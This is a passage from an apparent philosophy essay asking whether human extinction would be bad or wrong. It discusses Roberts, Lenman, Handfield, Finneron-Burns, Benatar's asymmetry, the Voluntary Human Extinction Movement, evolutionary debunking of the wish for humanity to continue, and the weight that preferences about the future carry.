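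The belief that adding happy people is neutral also needs careful wording. Suppose a couple could have no child, a child with a life worth 5, or the same child with a life worth 10. If having a child always leaves the world as good as not having one, both lives are as good as no child, and so as good as each other, which is absurd. Roberts avoids this by saying that an extra life is neutral only if no available outcome is better for that person. On her view, a future full of happy people doesn't make survival better than extinction, but we could make things worse by giving future people worse lives than we could have given them.

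### Ending later, and wronging nobody

In *On becoming extinct* (2002), Lenman argues that the timing of extinction doesn't matter from an impersonal point of view, because extinction will happen some time and it makes "no very obvious difference" when. Handfield develops this reasoning in *A good exit*. The stars will eventually burn out, so humanity can't last forever, and some generation will be the last and have its projects cut short. Postponing extinction only passes this misfortune on to another generation.

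Each generation still has a reason to postpone extinction. A generation with successors avoids being the last, and the later people who become the last are no worse off, because otherwise they would never have existed. Lenman compares our dismay at being the last generation to that of a couple who have planned on having children and discover that they can't. So people who recoil from the infertility scenario may be reacting to what they themselves would lose rather than to a loss for the world.

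The argument about timing seems to imply that it doesn't matter when a person dies, since everybody dies at some time. But it does matter whether they die at 20 or at 80. Lenman's defenders could answer that a longer life is better for the person who lives it, whereas a longer human history isn't better for anyone in the same way. That answer works only if the good lives in the extra centuries don't count, and McMahan thinks they do.

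Handfield assumes, for the sake of argument, that sufficiently good lives make the world better. He still expects humanity to eventually reach circumstances in which new lives would be so wretched that it would be better not to create them. The people alive then might have to choose between their own need for successors and an impartial duty to have none. If he is right, people could have a strong and reasonable wish for humanity to go on even when it ought to end.

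Elizabeth Finneron-Burns asks whether extinction would be wrong, rather than whether it would be bad. In *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017), she takes a contractualist approach, on which an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. She considers four possible objections to extinction: it would prevent millions of births, end rational life and civilization, cause people pain or early death, and traumatize them. She accepts only the last two, because those harms happen to people who can object. On this view, it would be wrong to release a substance that secretly sterilized everyone, but it would not be wrong if everyone freely chose not to have children.

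In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) dispute the assumption, which they find in both Finneron-Burns and Frick, that merely possible people cannot be victims of harm. But even if Finneron-Burns is right, extinction could be terrible without wronging anyone. For example, an asteroid that killed everyone would wrong nobody, because asteroids don't act. Someone who believes that a shared wish reveals value can therefore accept her whole argument and say that the wish is about what is bad, not about what we owe to one another.

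### Why some people would prefer extinction

David Benatar, a South African philosopher, argues that being born is always a harm. His argument depends on an asymmetry between pain and pleasure:

| | If the person exists | If the person never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Bad | Its absence is good |
| Pleasure | Good | Its absence is not bad |

Benatar says that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, but that the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is missing out. On his view, existing therefore has an advantage and a drawback, while never existing has only an advantage. According to Torres, Benatar would apparently call a world without people positively good.

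On this view, a blissful life with a single pinprick is worse than no life, which is hard to believe. Benatar supports the asymmetry by showing that it explains common beliefs, such as the belief that people have a duty not to create miserable children but no duty to create happy ones. Roberts's principle explains the same pair of beliefs without implying that a happy life is a harm. This removes much of the support for Benatar's asymmetry, because one can accept the ordinary beliefs he starts from and still reject his conclusion.

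Benatar distinguishes "killing-extinction" from "dying-extinction" and accepts only the latter, through people choosing not to have children. He even thinks it might be justified to create some new people in order to phase humanity out gradually, because the last generation's lives could be so miserable. He therefore takes the suffering in the infertility scenario seriously, but denies that it is a reason for humanity to go on indefinitely.

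The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement wants people to stop having children for the sake of the rest of nature. Its motto is "May we live long and die out", and Torres says that it rejects any method that would cause suffering or shorten lives. Daily Philosophy's *Better for Us if You Leave Now* discusses how humanity could disappear without harming other species. Nuclear war would do too much damage, but a childless world like the one in *Children of Men* might not. Infertility suits environmental pro-extinctionists unusually well because it would spare the forests that a war would burn. Someone who cares about nature but not especially about people might therefore find a childless world hopeful.

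Few people agree with the human extinction movement, but that doesn't show it is wrong. People who want humanity to continue are judging their own species, and other animals might disagree if they could be asked. Their wish is therefore a poor guide to whether humans do other animals more harm than good.

### Where the intuition might come from

A debunking argument is meant to undermine a belief by showing that people would hold it whether or not it was true. Natural selection favours people who want children and look after them. Their descendants would probably find universal infertility horrifying even if extinction were not bad. If so, their horror is not evidence that extinction would be bad.

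This explains why people want children of their own better than it explains why they want humanity to continue. Growiec and Prettner include a "selfish gene" version of their model, in which concern for later generations depends on the genes people pass on. A child carries only half of a parent's genome, and the share halves again with each generation. If generations are thirty years apart, a descendant in the year 3000 would carry, on average, about one four-billionth of your genome through any one line of descent. Evolution also does little to favor caring about the species as such, because effort spent on it helps rivals' children as much as one's own.

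Concern for strangers in the distant future must therefore have another source, such as culture or reasoning, or be a side effect of love for one's children. If it is a side effect, the debunking argument still has some force. Researchers could test this by comparing parents with people who have never wanted children. If the infertility scenario upset both groups equally, an urge to reproduce would be a less likely explanation.

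Sadness about the last generation may also affect what people say about the world after it. Da Silva suspects that people are averse to extinction because they associate it with suffering. *The Extinction of the Human Species Won't Matter*, a post on the blog *The Philosopher's Beard*, similarly argues that people learn about extinction mainly from disaster films, which have to show humanity dying out because an empty planet would be dull to watch. Torres adds that the end of humanity could cause a special kind of despair, since people couldn't comfort each other by saying that it isn't the end of the world.

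Glover stipulates that his pill removes this suffering, but readers can accept that and still picture empty playgrounds. An experiment could better separate concern for the last generation from concern for humanity's survival. Researchers could describe a scenario to participants in which everyone on earth has become infertile, and tell half of them that a thriving human colony survives on a planet too distant to contact. The last people on earth would be equally lonely in both versions. If participants minded much less when the colony existed, they must care about humanity continuing as well as about the last generation.

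Schubert and colleagues found that wording also affects the answers. This makes the comparison with near-extinction unreliable, but most people in every version still ranked extinction as the worst outcome.

These doubts apply equally to the intuitions on the other side. Most people would probably say that a couple does nothing wrong by not having a third child, but many would say that it would matter if no more children were ever born. Both intuitions are about people who never exist, so a change of framing can produce either one. People also have a motive to believe that they owe nothing to children they don't conceive, because that belief lets them have as few as they like. Handfield says that common intuitions about possible people are "rife with inconsistency", so some of them must be wrong, but the inconsistency doesn't show which.

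Natural selection also explains why people hate pain and fear death, and equivalence theorists rely on both being bad. They can answer that anyone in agony knows directly that it is bad, while nobody has ever experienced a world without people. That difference is real, but it doesn't support the belief that a painless early death is bad, since nobody experiences being dead either. Someone who rejects the wish for humanity to continue because it evolved should be equally suspicious of that belief.

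The debunking arguments should therefore make people less confident that extinction is bad in itself, but not confident that it isn't. They leave the shared wish as weak evidence. The evidence would be stronger if people still had the wish after thinking carefully about cases like Glover's pill, and if people who didn't want children shared it.

### Giving weight to a wish without proving it right

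A preference can matter simply because people have it. A town council might keep an ugly clock tower because residents love it, without having to prove that it is beautiful. Similarly, a government could spend money on humanity's survival because its citizens want humanity to survive, whether or not Parfit or Frick is right about what would be lost in extinction.

Evolutionary explanations of the wish do little to weaken this argument. People don't dismiss an infertile couple's longing for a child on the grounds that natural selection produced it. The argument is weakened more if the wish depends on a mistaken belief. Someone who wants humanity to continue only because they imagine that the last generation would starve, and who would stop minding extinction if robots looked after everyone, wants to prevent starvation rather than extinction.

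Equivalence theorists can accept the argument too, because it concerns the wishes of people who exist. But they might ask whether it harms people if their wishes go unfulfilled after they die. Parfit imagined meeting a stranger who is thought to have a fatal disease. He hopes that she will recover, then forgets about her. Years later she recovers without his knowing, and it seems odd to say that this makes his life go better. People's wish about the year 3000 could be like this, or it could be more like a wish about what happens to their children or their life's work, which people usually take more seriously.

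Respecting a preference also doesn't mean doing whatever it takes to satisfy it. In James's novel, the state requires women to undergo fertility examinations so that humanity might continue. Even if 99% of people wanted humanity to continue, that would be a poor reason to force anyone to have a child. Similarly, a wish for extinction doesn't entitle members of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement to require their neighbours to be childless.

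A wish gives people this kind of reason only while someone has it. If everyone alive in 2400 were content for humanity to end and freely chose to have no children, nobody alive would be disappointed. The wishes of people today might still count for something, as the wishes in a will do, but few would expect them to bind every later generation. Someone who called the choice made in 2400 a terrible mistake would have to believe that humanity's future has value whether or not anyone wants it.
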